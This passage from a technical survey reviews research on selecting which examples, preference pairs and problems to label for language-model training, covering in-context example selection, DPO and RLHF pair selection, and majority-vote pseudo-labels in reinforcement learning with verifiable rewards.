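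Uncertainty sampling may fail for in-context learning because a prompt uses examples differently from training. In training, a confusing example produces a large error, which changes the weights in a way that can carry over to related examples. In a prompt, an example has to demonstrate the task, and a confusing one does that poorly.

Margatina and colleagues also measured uncertainty differently. They had no classification layer from which to read label probabilities, so they used perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the words of a text. An oddly worded text can therefore have high perplexity even when its label is obvious.

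Other results suggest the failure is not general. The smallest GPT models did better with low-perplexity examples, but GPT-NeoX, the largest of the family, did better with high-perplexity ones. Su and colleagues found that labeling the texts on which the model was least confident beat random selection by two to three points on three tasks. Their system retrieved similar examples for each input, so a difficult example mostly appeared in prompts where it was relevant.

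### Labeling for known test inputs

Sometimes the developer already has every input the model will face, such as a fixed collection of chemistry papers. The developer can then choose which examples to label with the aim of doing well on those particular inputs, which is called transductive selection. *Optimal Design for Adaptive In-Context Prompt Tuning in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a problem in experimental design, the branch of statistics that studies which measurements to take.

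Their first method, GO, pretends that the answer is a linear function of an input's features. Let Σ be the current uncertainty about that function, written as a covariance matrix. The variance of the prediction for a test input x* is then x*ᵀ Σ x*. GO labels the candidate x that most reduces the largest variance over the test inputs:

next item = argmin over x of [max over x* of x*ᵀ (Σ⁻¹ + x xᵀ)⁻¹ x*].

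Suppose two test inputs have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a variance of 1. Labeling an example identical to the first input would halve the variance there and leave the second at 1. Labeling an example midway between them, at (0.71, 0.71), would lower both to 0.75. GO chooses the midway example because it reduces the largest variance. The formula doesn't contain the labels, so GO can choose all the examples before any are labeled.

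Real language models aren't linear, and a surprising label may change which example is most useful to label next. The second method, SAL, therefore uses the language model itself. It generates a plausible label for a candidate, adds the labeled candidate to the prompt and samples two answers to each test input. If the answers differ widely, the example has done little to reduce the model's uncertainty. SAL chooses the candidate that makes the largest disagreement on any test input as small as possible. With 100 candidates, 20 test inputs and five rounds, this takes about 20,000 sampled answers, so Mukherjee and colleagues use GO to reduce the candidates to five in each round.

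The experiments used five labels and 20 test inputs on Mistral-7B, Vicuna-13B and Falcon-40B. The table shows error rates averaged over the three models. The entropy rule follows Active-Prompt, a method for choosing which questions need a written rationale.

| Selection rule | Four datasets of numerical features | Three short-text tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49% | 53% |
| Nearest to a test input | 66% | 75% |
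| Highest entropy | 59% | 61% |
| GO | 47% | 42% |
| SAL | 46% | 46% |

On the numerical datasets, GO and SAL had almost no advantage over random choice. They did better on the text tasks, which Mukherjee and colleagues made themselves. The spread between trials was often 10 to 30 percentage points, so individual comparisons are unreliable. Similarity did badly in these experiments, although it was the best rule in those of Margatina and colleagues. With only five labels for 20 inputs, the nearest-neighbor rule can use all of them on close matches to a few inputs and leave the others without relevant examples.

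Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ALLabel*, designed a method for extracting information, such as the temperature and duration of a chemical reaction, from a fixed collection of scientific texts. The first fifth of the labeling budget goes to texts that differ from one another. The next three-fifths go to texts that are among the nearest neighbors of many others. The method then finds texts that still have no close labeled neighbor and uses the last fifth to label examples for them. Chen and colleagues call this last stage uncertainty sampling, but it relies on similarity and does not use the model's confidence.

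With GPT-4o and three examples per prompt, labeling 5% to 10% of a collection gave about the same accuracy as labeling all of it. The three collections contained between 498 and 696 texts, so 5% is about 25 to 35 labels. Every text in the pool was also a test input, which suits a one-time extraction job but doesn't test how well the labels would work for papers that arrive later.

### Scores from inside the model

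Most selection studies compare final accuracy without checking whether a rule's score tracks the usefulness of individual examples. Osman, Merrett and Middleton (2026) checked this in *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning*. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they put each of 1,119 candidate examples before each of 1,172 test questions, one example at a time. This took about 1.3 million prompts per model and gave the true accuracy for every candidate.

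Osman and colleagues then tried to predict that accuracy from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process a prompt. Their scores included the activations' average size, variance and largest value. They also changed which tokens could draw on which others, so that information could flow both ways between the example and the question.

None of the activation-based scores reliably predicted which examples would give the highest accuracy. The Spearman rank correlation between score and accuracy never exceeded 0.33 in absolute value on any of the four tasks. This correlation is 1 or −1 when one ranking determines the other and 0 when the two are unrelated, so the scores accounted for at most about a tenth of the variation in rank. The choice of example clearly mattered on ARC-Challenge with Llama-3.2-3B, where some examples gave lower accuracy than a prompt with no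 example, but no score picked out the best one.

Osman and colleagues suspect that each activation mixes many features that simple statistics cannot separate. They tested only models with three to eight billion parameters, with one example per prompt. The result doesn't rule out methods that first separate the features.

### Long contexts and newer models

Many recent models accept hundreds or thousands of examples in one prompt, which weakens the original reason for choosing them carefully. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) reports that retrieving similar examples for each input worked far better than random choice when prompts were short. With the longest prompts, using the same random set for every input scored at most five points lower than retrieval. The gap was 1.8 points on a question-classification task with 2,000 examples.

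*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared methods of selecting examples with random choice on 18 datasets, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. With 64 examples per prompt, selecting for similarity significantly beat random choice in five of 54 comparisons, and selecting for diversity did in seven. Selecting only difficult examples beat it in three, about as many as chance could produce. Six of the seven successes for diversity were among the 15 classification comparisons, so selecting for diversity may still be worthwhile in classification tasks. The order of the examples made no clear difference.

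Baek and colleagues explain the result by coverage. They measured the region that the examples' embeddings span and found that 64 examples spanned over 80% of the full dataset's region on almost every task. A selection rule can therefore add little coverage to a random set of that size. Random choice also reduces the computation needed to process prompts, because the system can store its computations for one fixed set and reuse them.

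In these experiments, researchers chose among examples that already had labels. For a developer who still has to buy labels, how many to buy matters more than which examples to label, because accuracy generally rose with more examples until the context was nearly full. On tasks with few examples, Baek and colleagues raised performance by 5% by having the model write and filter more examples.

Other systems extend a small set of human labels with pseudo-labels, which the model generates. Zhang and colleagues added 150 model labels to 150 human labels and gained up to one point over the human labels alone on four of five tasks. *VIOLA* (2026) applies the same approach to video. Experts label clips chosen for typicality and uncertainty, the model labels the rest using those clips as examples, and retrieval draws on both groups.

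Selection can still help with long prompts if it accounts for the test inputs. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin et al., 2025) combines a few examples similar to the current input with a larger fixed set chosen to match the centers of clusters of test inputs. This method consistently beat random selection with Gemini Pro and Flash, and the fixed set could still be stored and reused.

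The strongest recent evidence for selection comes from tasks with detailed output rules, where Bai and colleagues found the large gains from token coverage. Their prompts contained eight examples, well below the number at which Baek and colleagues found that selection stopped helping. The lead over random selection shrank from 6.3 points with 16 labels to 2.9 with 64. A check with GPT-5.4-mini on two of the six datasets gave the same ranking of methods, but Bai and colleagues tested no current frontier model.

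Bai and colleagues also added notes to some of the labeled examples. The model first answers each labeled item using the others as examples. When an answer is wrong, GPT-4.1 compares it with the correct one and writes a note on how to handle similar cases. The system includes the note whenever it retrieves that example. The notes added 1.6 points with 16 labels and 2.4 with 64, without any further human work. With 64 labels, they added almost as much as token coverage had.

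The notes depend on correct labels from people. When the model criticized its own output without seeing the correct label, accuracy fell by 1.7 points on a disease-name task and 5 points on a query-writing task. On the query-writing task, accuracy with notes written without labels was slightly lower than with no notes.

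## Choosing response pairs for people to compare

In a preference comparison, the model writes the items to be compared, whereas labels and in-context examples start from items that already exist. A developer can therefore generate many responses before paying anyone to read two. N responses to a prompt form N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs, so eight responses give 28 pairs, 16 give 120 and 30 give 435. The annotator still compares only one pair, so a larger pool adds computing time but no human work.

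### Three rules for picking a pair

A reward model can predict the annotator's choice for every pair in the pool. The small-gap rule picks the two responses with the closest predicted scores, because the annotator's choice between them is hardest to predict. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information one comparison gives about the difference in scores is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the annotator prefers the first response. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9.

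The large-gap rule picks the two responses whose predicted scores are farthest apart. When one response is clearly better, the label is reliable and the model can learn from the difference. Labels for near-ties are almost random, so training on them pushes the model in an arbitrary direction.

The variance rule uses an ensemble of reward models. Each member predicts the probability that the first response wins, and the rule picks the pair for which these predictions vary most. Suppose two members predict 0.5 and 0.5 for one pair, 0.95 and 0.95 for a second, and 0.5 and 0.9 for a third. The small-gap rule picks the first pair, the large-gap rule the second, and the variance rule the third. Variance reflects epistemic uncertainty, so the variance rule avoids pairs that the members agree are tied and pairs for which they agree on a clear winner.

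In DPO, the score of a response y is β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The implicit margin is the difference between two responses' scores, and the explicit margin is the difference between the scores a separate reward model gives them. Part of the disagreement about small and large margins comes from treating the two kinds as the same.

### Why small and large gaps can both look right

Earlier studies had found that training works better on pairs with large explicit margins, and also on pairs with small implicit margins. A pair with two large margins is therefore good by one test and bad by the other. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, reconcile the two findings with a single score:

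score = |explicit margin| − |implicit margin|.

The score is high when two responses differ greatly in quality but the model does not yet distinguish them. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B did better when trained on the top 40% of pairs by this score than on the top 40% by either margin alone.

The absolute values protect against mistakes by the reward model. In one example, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2, while the language model preferred the correct one by 5.5. Keeping the signs would give a score of 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and would rank this mislabeled pair near the top. With absolute values, the score is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. But the same formula gives a low score to pairs on which the language model is confidently wrong. These pairs would be valuable to show a person, who could say which model was wrong.

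Huang and colleagues filtered pairs that a reward model had already labeled, but a developer about to buy the first comparisons may have no reliable explicit margin. Other work on filtering also gives conflicting advice. *Less is More* (2025) reports that the two kinds of margin correlate only weakly, and recommends giving low priority to any pair with a small margin of either kind. In *Towards Spec Learning* (2026), a language model wrote a set of principles from 20 labeled pairs, and the principles were better when the pairs were chosen at random than when they had large or small gaps.

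Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, tested choosing pairs before they are labeled. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 10,000 labeled examples, had it write eight responses to each of 20,000 new instructions, and used the implicit margin to pick one of the 28 possible pairs for each instruction. A fixed reward model labeled the chosen pairs in place of human annotators. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4, smallest-margin pairs gave better results than random pairs, and largest-margin pairs gave worse.

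Yang and colleagues found the same order when they used margins to choose among instructions. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the other 15,000 made the model worse, while adding the 5,000 with the smallest margins made it better. Over three rounds of labeling and training, small-margin selection improved the model each time. Random selection helped for one or two rounds, and then performance fell.

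An earlier study by Muldrew and colleagues favored pairs with large implicit margins. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the study's very small labeling budget and its use of a starting model with no preference training. The DPO loss shows why the starting model could matter. Each comparison changes the weights in proportion to 1 − σ(m), where m is the margin in favor of the response the annotator chose. This factor is always 0.5 for a predicted tie. For a predicted margin of 2.2, it is 0.1 if the annotator agrees with the model and 0.9 if not, so pairs with large margins produce large corrections when the model is often wrong.

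That cannot be the full explanation, because the largest-margin predictions in Yang and colleagues' experiments were still wrong 37% to 39% of the time, and choosing those pairs did harm anyway. They suspect that the model overfitted to pairs it was already confident about. The error rate also shows that the implicit margin only weakly predicts an annotator's choice.

Yang and colleagues also tested when to spend the budget. They divided 30,000 instructions among three rounds and used small-margin selection in each.

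| Instructions in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Win rate, reward model as evaluator | Win rate, GPT-4 as evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 19.1% | 12.1% |
| 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 19.6% | 13.1% |
| 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 19.4% | 13.5% |

They recommend using more of the budget in the early rounds, because a better early model writes better responses for later ones. The evidence for this is weak, since the two evaluators disagree about whether early or even spending is best, and the two options differ by at most 0.4 points. Both evaluators rank late spending last.

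### What it costs to settle a near-tie

There is also a theoretical case for choosing pairs with small score gaps, but it depends on what the developer wants to learn. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) try to predict the preferred response in every pair from a fixed pool. They use the answers collected so far to estimate each pair's score gap and a confidence interval around it.

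Standard experimental designs try to shrink the widest intervals. But an interval from 1 to 5 lies entirely above zero, so the preferred response is already clear, whereas the much narrower interval from −0.2 to 0.4 leaves it open. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule therefore queries the pair with the largest

remaining uncertainty = half the interval's width − |estimated gap|.

This is 2 − 3 = −1 for the first interval and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 for the second, so the rule picks the second.

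Zhao and Jun also derive a bound on the number of answers needed, which depends on the actual gaps in the pool. They describe each pair by a feature vector z and assume that its true gap is z·θ*, where θ* is a set of unknown weights. If λ gives the share of queries that goes to each pair, and H(λ) is the information those queries provide, the main term of the bound is

ρ* = min over λ of [max over z of zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z / (z·θ*)²].

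Halving a gap roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to settle it, because the gap is squared in the denominator. Suppose d pairs have features that do not overlap, and all have a gap of 1 except one, which has a small gap ε. A rule based only on interval width needs on the order of d/ε² answers, because it narrows every interval as far as the hardest pair requires. The greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the width-based rule needs 10,000 answers and the greedy rule needs 200.

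A matching lower bound shows that, if no true gap exceeds B, the main term is within a factor of 1/(8κ) of the best possible, where κ = σ(B)(1 − σ(B)). The factor is about 1.4 when B is 2.2 and about 19 when B is 5, so the guarantee weakens as the largest gap grows.

Pursuing this goal can waste answers if a developer mainly wants a better language model. In the example, half of the 200 answers go to one pair whose better response is preferred only 52.5% of the time, and a model that chose the worse response would do almost as well. An exact tie would take an unlimited number of answers to settle, so the theory has to assume there are none. Zhao and Jun leave open how a more accurate reward model affects the language model trained on it.

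Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, start from the final model instead. They choose all the pairs before any labels exist, as a developer must when sending one large batch to annotators. After DPO on n comparisons, the shortfall from the best achievable model is at most a constant times

(1/n) · tr(I Σ⁻¹).

Here Σ measures how well the chosen pairs cover each direction in which the model's parameters could change, and I measures how much an error in that direction would affect the model's output. A lower bound of the same form applies to any method that learns from the same comparisons, so minimizing the trace is a sensible goal.

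Suppose there are only two directions, and errors in the first matter nine times as much. If a share s of the comparisons informs the first direction and the rest inform the second, the trace is 9/s + 1/(1 − s). An even split gives 20. The best split gives the first direction 75% of the comparisons and lowers the trace to 16, so the same accuracy takes 20% fewer labels. The matrices depend on the best model, which nobody knows in advance, so Han and colleagues calculate them from the starting model, which works if the two models are close.

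In a simulation that satisfied the theory's assumptions, the design reduced the shortfall by 4% to 44% compared with an earlier experimental design. It also improved results for GPT-2-large, using 175 comparisons of film reviews, and for Pythia-2.8B, using about half of a pool of 160,800 dialogue pairs. These language model tests used small, old models and compared the chosen pairs with arbitrary ones, such as the first 175 in the list.

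### A tenfold saving in comparisons

The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human annotator. It converted its scores for the two responses into a Bradley-Terry probability and chose between them at random according to that probability, so two responses with equal scores were equally likely to be chosen.

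The system works through the prompts in batches of 64:

1. The current language model writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. An ensemble of 100 small networks, which share one large network beneath them, predicts the annotator's choice for each of the 120 pairs.
3. The annotator compares the pair for which the 100 predictions vary most.
4. The choices update the reward model and the ensemble.
5. The reward model's judgments then update the language model, and the next batch begins.

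Each member of the ensemble adds a fixed random network to a trainable one, which helps the members differ where they have little data. The additional networks increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

For a prompt that asked for the sentiment of a comment about drinking water, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral." A person's choice in the highest-variance pair shows which reading of the comment is right, while a choice in the other pair would show at most a preference in wording.

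With fewer than 20,000 choices, this system matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. But the two differ in more than how they choose pairs. Asghari and colleagues compared four training arms:

| Arm | Model that writes the responses | Pair the annotator compares |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model throughout | Random |
| Periodic | A model retrained after every 25,600 choices | Random |
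| Online | The current model, updated after every 64 choices | Random |
| Information-directed | The current model, updated after every 64 choices | Greatest variance |

The offline and online arms both use random pairs, but in the online arm the responses can improve as training proceeds. The information-directed arm also selects pairs by variance. Asghari and colleagues report large gains from each change, but they give the tenfold figure only for the two together and do not say how much of it comes from selection.

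The online arm also has advantages over the offline arm besides fresh responses. It trains the language model on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses, whereas the offline arm uses random pairs. It also adds a small positive constant to every training signal, which prevents the collapse in performance that earlier online methods suffered after a number of batches. Comparing the information-directed arm with the online arm is a cleaner test of selection. The information-directed arm has a more elaborate output network, but adding a network of this kind did not help the other arms.

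Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving, with one million choices doing the work of one billion. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates, where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted separately for each method. They then extended both curves far beyond the 200,000 prompts in the experiment, by a factor of five for the new method and 5,000 for offline training. If the saving is tenfold at 20,000 choices and 1,000-fold at one million, the number of offline choices needed must grow as roughly the 2.2 power of the number of information-directed ones. With a power of 1.9, the projected saving would be about 340-fold, so a modest error in the fitted curves would change the headline figure a great deal.

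The same simulated annotator supplied the training choices and judged the final win rates, and no separate test measured whether the model kept its other abilities.

### When random pairs do as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reached a much less favorable conclusion about selection. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters by online DPO, in which the current model writes the responses and learns directly from the choices between them. Their selection rule first picks the prompts on which the model's responses have the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest implicit margin. The baseline picks random pairs from the same kind of pool.

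The annotators were three reward models (DeBERTa, Skywork and Beaver) and OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Each also judged the win rate against the starting model. Oh and colleagues also tested the trained models on seven standard benchmarks. The table shows a range of outcomes, averaged over three runs.

| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random / selected | Change in benchmark accuracy (points), random / selected |
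|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85% / 66% | +0.5 / +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 61% / 62% | +1.2 / +0.3 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 55% / 76% | −9.6 / +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 79% / 97% | −12.4 / −0.4 |
| General instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 55% / 49% | +0.1 / +0.1 |
| General instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 81% / 44% | +1.1 / −9.4 |
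| General instructions, Skywork | Gemma-2B | 53% / 56% | −9.6 / −9.4 |

Selecting pairs did not consistently raise the win rate. With judges from the GPT-5 family, random pairs did better in all six comparisons on these two tasks, by 3 to 19 points. Oh and colleagues suggest that a strong pre-trained model already writes a pool of useful pairs, so selection adds little.

The clearest benefit of selection was preventing collapse. On the harmlessness task, some Gemma-2B runs with random pairs lost much of their general ability, while the runs with selected pairs stayed close to their starting accuracy. Selection did not reliably prevent losses, however. On general instructions with the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points with either method, and with the DeBERTa judge, Llama-3.2-3B did badly with selected pairs but not with random ones.

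A win rate can stay high despite such a collapse. In one Gemma-2B run with the Beaver judge, the average response started at 206 characters. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the model's win rate under that judge was still above 70%. This is a reason to be cautious about any result that rests on one simulated judge, including the tenfold saving.

Selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of querying and training, compared with nine seconds for random pairs, or 20.2 times as long. These times exclude labeling. The extra three minutes matter a lot when a reward model compares responses almost instantly, but much less when people have to read and compare a batch of long responses.

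### Explaining the disagreement

The two studies conflict partly because they used different baselines. The tenfold saving is relative to offline training, while Oh and colleagues compared selection with random pairs in online training. Their baseline therefore already had fresh responses from the current model, which account for an unknown share of the DeepMind gain. The difference in baselines doesn't explain why Asghari and colleagues found that variance selection improved on random pairs within online training.

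Model size probably does not explain the difference, since nine billion parameters is not far above seven billion. The judge clearly affects the results, but Oh and colleagues found no consistent gain with four families of judges, so Gemini alone is probably not the explanation either.

The selection rules are a more likely cause. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, and its second step selects for the largest implicit margins, which Yang and colleagues had found to be worse than random selection. The result from Oh and colleagues is good evidence against that rule but provides little evidence about ensemble variance.

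The studies also differ in whether they use a reward model to train the language model. In DPO, a comparison trains the language model only on the two responses that the annotator read, whereas a reward model can apply what it learns to other responses. For every 64 choices, the DeepMind online method updates the language model on 512 ordered pairs, half of them from prompts that no annotator has seen. Asghari and colleagues found that online training without a reward model did better than offline training but much worse than their main method.

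*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) allows a test of these two explanations because it tries many rules for selecting pairs in one system and uses the resulting data for both purposes. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models each wrote a response, an ensemble predicted the scores, and a language model judged the selected pair. Melikidze and colleagues then used the same pairs to train one model with DPO and a separate reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO scores are averages over four benchmarks.

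| Rule | What it selects | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain preference | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that are both likely to be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | One likely best and one likely worst response | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |
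| DeltaQwen | A large and a small Qwen 3 model, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

InfoMax is the closest of these to the DeepMind variance rule. It picks the pair with the widest gap between the highest and lowest plausible probabilities that one response wins. It did worse than random selection for DPO but 0.019 better for the reward model, just under the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. Uncertain pairs therefore seem more useful for training a reward model than for training a language model directly.

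This fits the design of the DeepMind system, which uses two rules for choosing pairs. The annotator compares the pairs for which the ensemble's predictions are most uncertain, and the reward model learns from the answers. Much of the language model's training then uses pairs made of the responses with the highest and lowest predicted scores, which need no human judgment. The small-gap and large-gap arguments conflict mainly when the same labeled pair has to both provide information about human preferences and train the language model, as in DPO.

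DPO needed far fewer comparisons with the large-gap rules. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than training on 60,000 random ones. Reward models gained less, needing about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full set without active selection. The advantage also depended on the training method, as random pairs worked very well with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, once there were enough of them.

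These results seem to contradict those of Yang and colleagues, who found that large gaps did harm. One difference is that Melikidze and colleagues predicted the gap with a reward model that kept learning from new judgments, while Yang and colleagues used the implicit margin, which is much less reliable. Melikidze and colleagues also drew responses from thirty models of very different sizes, which produce some excellent and some poor responses, so a large predicted gap usually reflects a real difference in quality. Yang and colleagues used eight responses from a single model. Those responses are more alike, and a large implicit margin among them may only reflect what the model has already learned to favor.

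A more varied pool does not always help. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of generating pairs for online training. When both responses came from the current model, the final win rate was 92.5%. When one came from the previous round's model and the other from the starting model, the win rate was 91.7% and the average reward was also lower. Zhang and colleagues think the mixed pairs were too easy.

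Instead of selecting responses from a pool, their own method trains the model to write different ones, by adding a bonus to the DPO objective for responses unlike those in past comparisons. After three rounds with Llama-3-8B, it scored 41.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 36.1% for ordinary online DPO, though most of the other gains were under two points.

DeltaQwen pairs a response from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters with one from a model with 0.6 billion, and assumes that the larger model's response is better. It had the highest DPO score without anyone judging the responses. When the gap between the models is that wide, the benefit comes from the contrast between the two responses, and an annotator would only confirm what the developer already expects. However, the method did much worse than random pairs for training a reward model, and it lost much of its advantage with IPO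 and SimPO.

A developer with a reward model in the training loop therefore has good reason to send people the pairs on which an ensemble disagrees, and to let the reward model label the pairs with an obvious difference. This disagreement can also help choose prompts. With DPO alone, the evidence favors pairs with a large gap in predicted quality, provided that a reward model makes the prediction and the pool contains real differences. The evidence for both recommendations comes from simulated annotators, which close comparisons do not slow or tire. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed every pair cost the same to label, which favors small gaps if people take longer over close calls.

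## Choosing which problems need a verified answer

In mathematics and logic, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually checks the model's final answer against a reference answer, which somebody has to work out first. Reference answers become harder to get as models approach expert ability, because fewer people can solve the problems still worth training on.

Most of the studies below train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO takes the rewards r, each 1 or 0, for a group of attempts at one problem and converts them into advantages:

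advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If two of eight attempts at a problem are right, each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

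### How majority votes reinforce their own errors

Label-free training avoids paying for answers. It treats the most common answer among the attempts as a pseudo-label and rewards the attempts that agree with it. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out the effect for a problem with two possible answers and three attempts per update. If the model gives one answer with probability p, the average push toward that answer is proportional to

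p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The push is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when it is below, so training strengthens whichever answer the model already prefers. Suppose the model gives the right answer 60% of the time on 60 problems and 40% of the time on another 40. Training can then raise its average accuracy from 52% to 60%, but the model ends up getting the 40 problems wrong every time.

On harder problems, the majority answer is less often correct, so training on it reinforces fewer correct answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of wrong majority answers rises sharply with difficulty. In an extreme case from *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with pseudo-labels that were nearly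 all wrong. Its attempts at the same problem came to agree almost completely, while its accuracy fell to zero.

Training can also make a model fail problems on which the majority answer was right. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3-1.7B ended up answering "1" to almost everything. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer is 1. The training reward rose throughout, from 1.35 to nearly 2, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the model was steadily improving.

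Ding attributes this kind of collapse to the weights that problems share. With N training problems, a preference specific to one problem receives only 1/N of the training signal, while a general bias toward some answer receives signal from all of them. When the model's votes are still split on most problems, a small bias can change some of the majority answers, and rewarding those answers then strengthens the bias. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle, so the bias has more time to grow.

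This fits a result that Ding cites from *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), which found that training was stable on 128 problems or fewer and consistently went wrong on 512 or more. In Ding's own experiments with a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. But forecasts based on the network's initial state were right no more often than always predicting collapse. He, Zuo and colleagues found that the timing of collapse depended on what the model had learned before this training, not on engineering choices.

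### What a corrected answer is worth

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed that ignoring problems with wrong pseudo-labels was enough to keep training stable. They used the reference answers to find those problems, which a developer with a limited budget cannot do, so they asked which wrong pseudo-labels are most worth paying to correct.

Their measure is the Corrective Advantage Gap. If A* is the list of advantages under the true answer and Ã the list under the pseudo-label, the gap is the distance between them:

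gap = ‖A* − Ã‖ = √(Σ (A*ᵢ − Ãᵢ)²).

Suppose five of eight attempts answer A, two answer B and one answers C. The pseudo-label is A, so those five attempts get an advantage of +0.77 and the other three get −1.29. The table shows the advantages that a verified answer would give instead, calculated with the population standard deviation.

| Right answer | Each A attempt | Each B attempt | The C attempt | Gap |
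|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 | 0 |
| B | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 5.28 |
| C | −0.38 | −0.38 | +2.65 | 4.88 |
| None of these | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.83 |

If A is right, the verified answer changes nothing, so the money is wasted. If B is right, the pseudo-label would have discouraged the only two correct attempts and encouraged five wrong ones, and the verified answer reverses both effects. If no attempt is right, the verified answer stops the model from learning a mistake but leaves no correct attempt to reinforce. The developer could get the same benefit for free by dropping the problem. A correction is therefore worth most when a minority of the attempts is right, because the model can learn from those attempts.

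Wang and colleagues also prove that a larger gap lowers the best possible agreement between the updates from the pseudo-label and the true answer. In the simplest case, where the attempts affect the weights equally and independently, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is 1 − gap²/(2G) for G attempts. When B is right, the cosine is −0.75, so the pseudo-label pushes the weights in a largely opposite direction. The guarantee is weaker when the attempts affect the weights unevenly. If the strongest effect is 100 times the weakest, the same gap guarantees only that the cosine is at most 0.87.

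### CARE: trusting, querying or dropping a problem

Nobody can calculate the gap without the answer, so Wang and colleagues built CARE (Correction-Aware Reliability Estimation) to predict it. CARE makes a decision about every problem in each training batch:

1. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, and a majority vote gives the pseudo-label.
2. A reliability classifier estimates the probability that the pseudo-label is right. CARE trusts the problems with the highest estimates and trains on their pseudo-labels, weighting each by its estimated probability.
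3. For every other problem, a value classifier predicts how many attempts outside the majority are right. CARE converts this prediction into an expected gap.
4. The problems with the largest expected gaps go to an annotator, up to the budget.
5. CARE drops the remaining problems from the update.
6. The new answers train the language model and both classifiers.

In the example above, the value classifier might give a 50% chance that no minority attempt is right, a 10% chance that one is and a 40% chance that two are. The expected gap is then 0.5 × 2.83 + 0.1 × 4.88 + 0.4 × 5.28 = 4.02. The classifier doesn't have to solve the problem, because the gap depends only on how many attempts are right. Both classifiers are small networks that use the language model's internal states, the length of each attempt and how the attempts are split among different answers.

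Dropping is the most common outcome. In a batch of 64 mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B, about 35 are dropped, about 13 are queried and 16 are trusted.

The experiments used 17,398 mathematics problems and 4,500 logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The four middle columns show results with a 20% annotation budget.

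| Task and model | No answers | Random | Highest entropy | Largest true gap | CARE | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B | 23.2 | 22.9 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 32.0 | 32.2 | 31.5 | 35.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 36.5 | 35.5 | 36.9 | 39.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Logic, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.6 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 14.7 | 21.0 | 20.9 |
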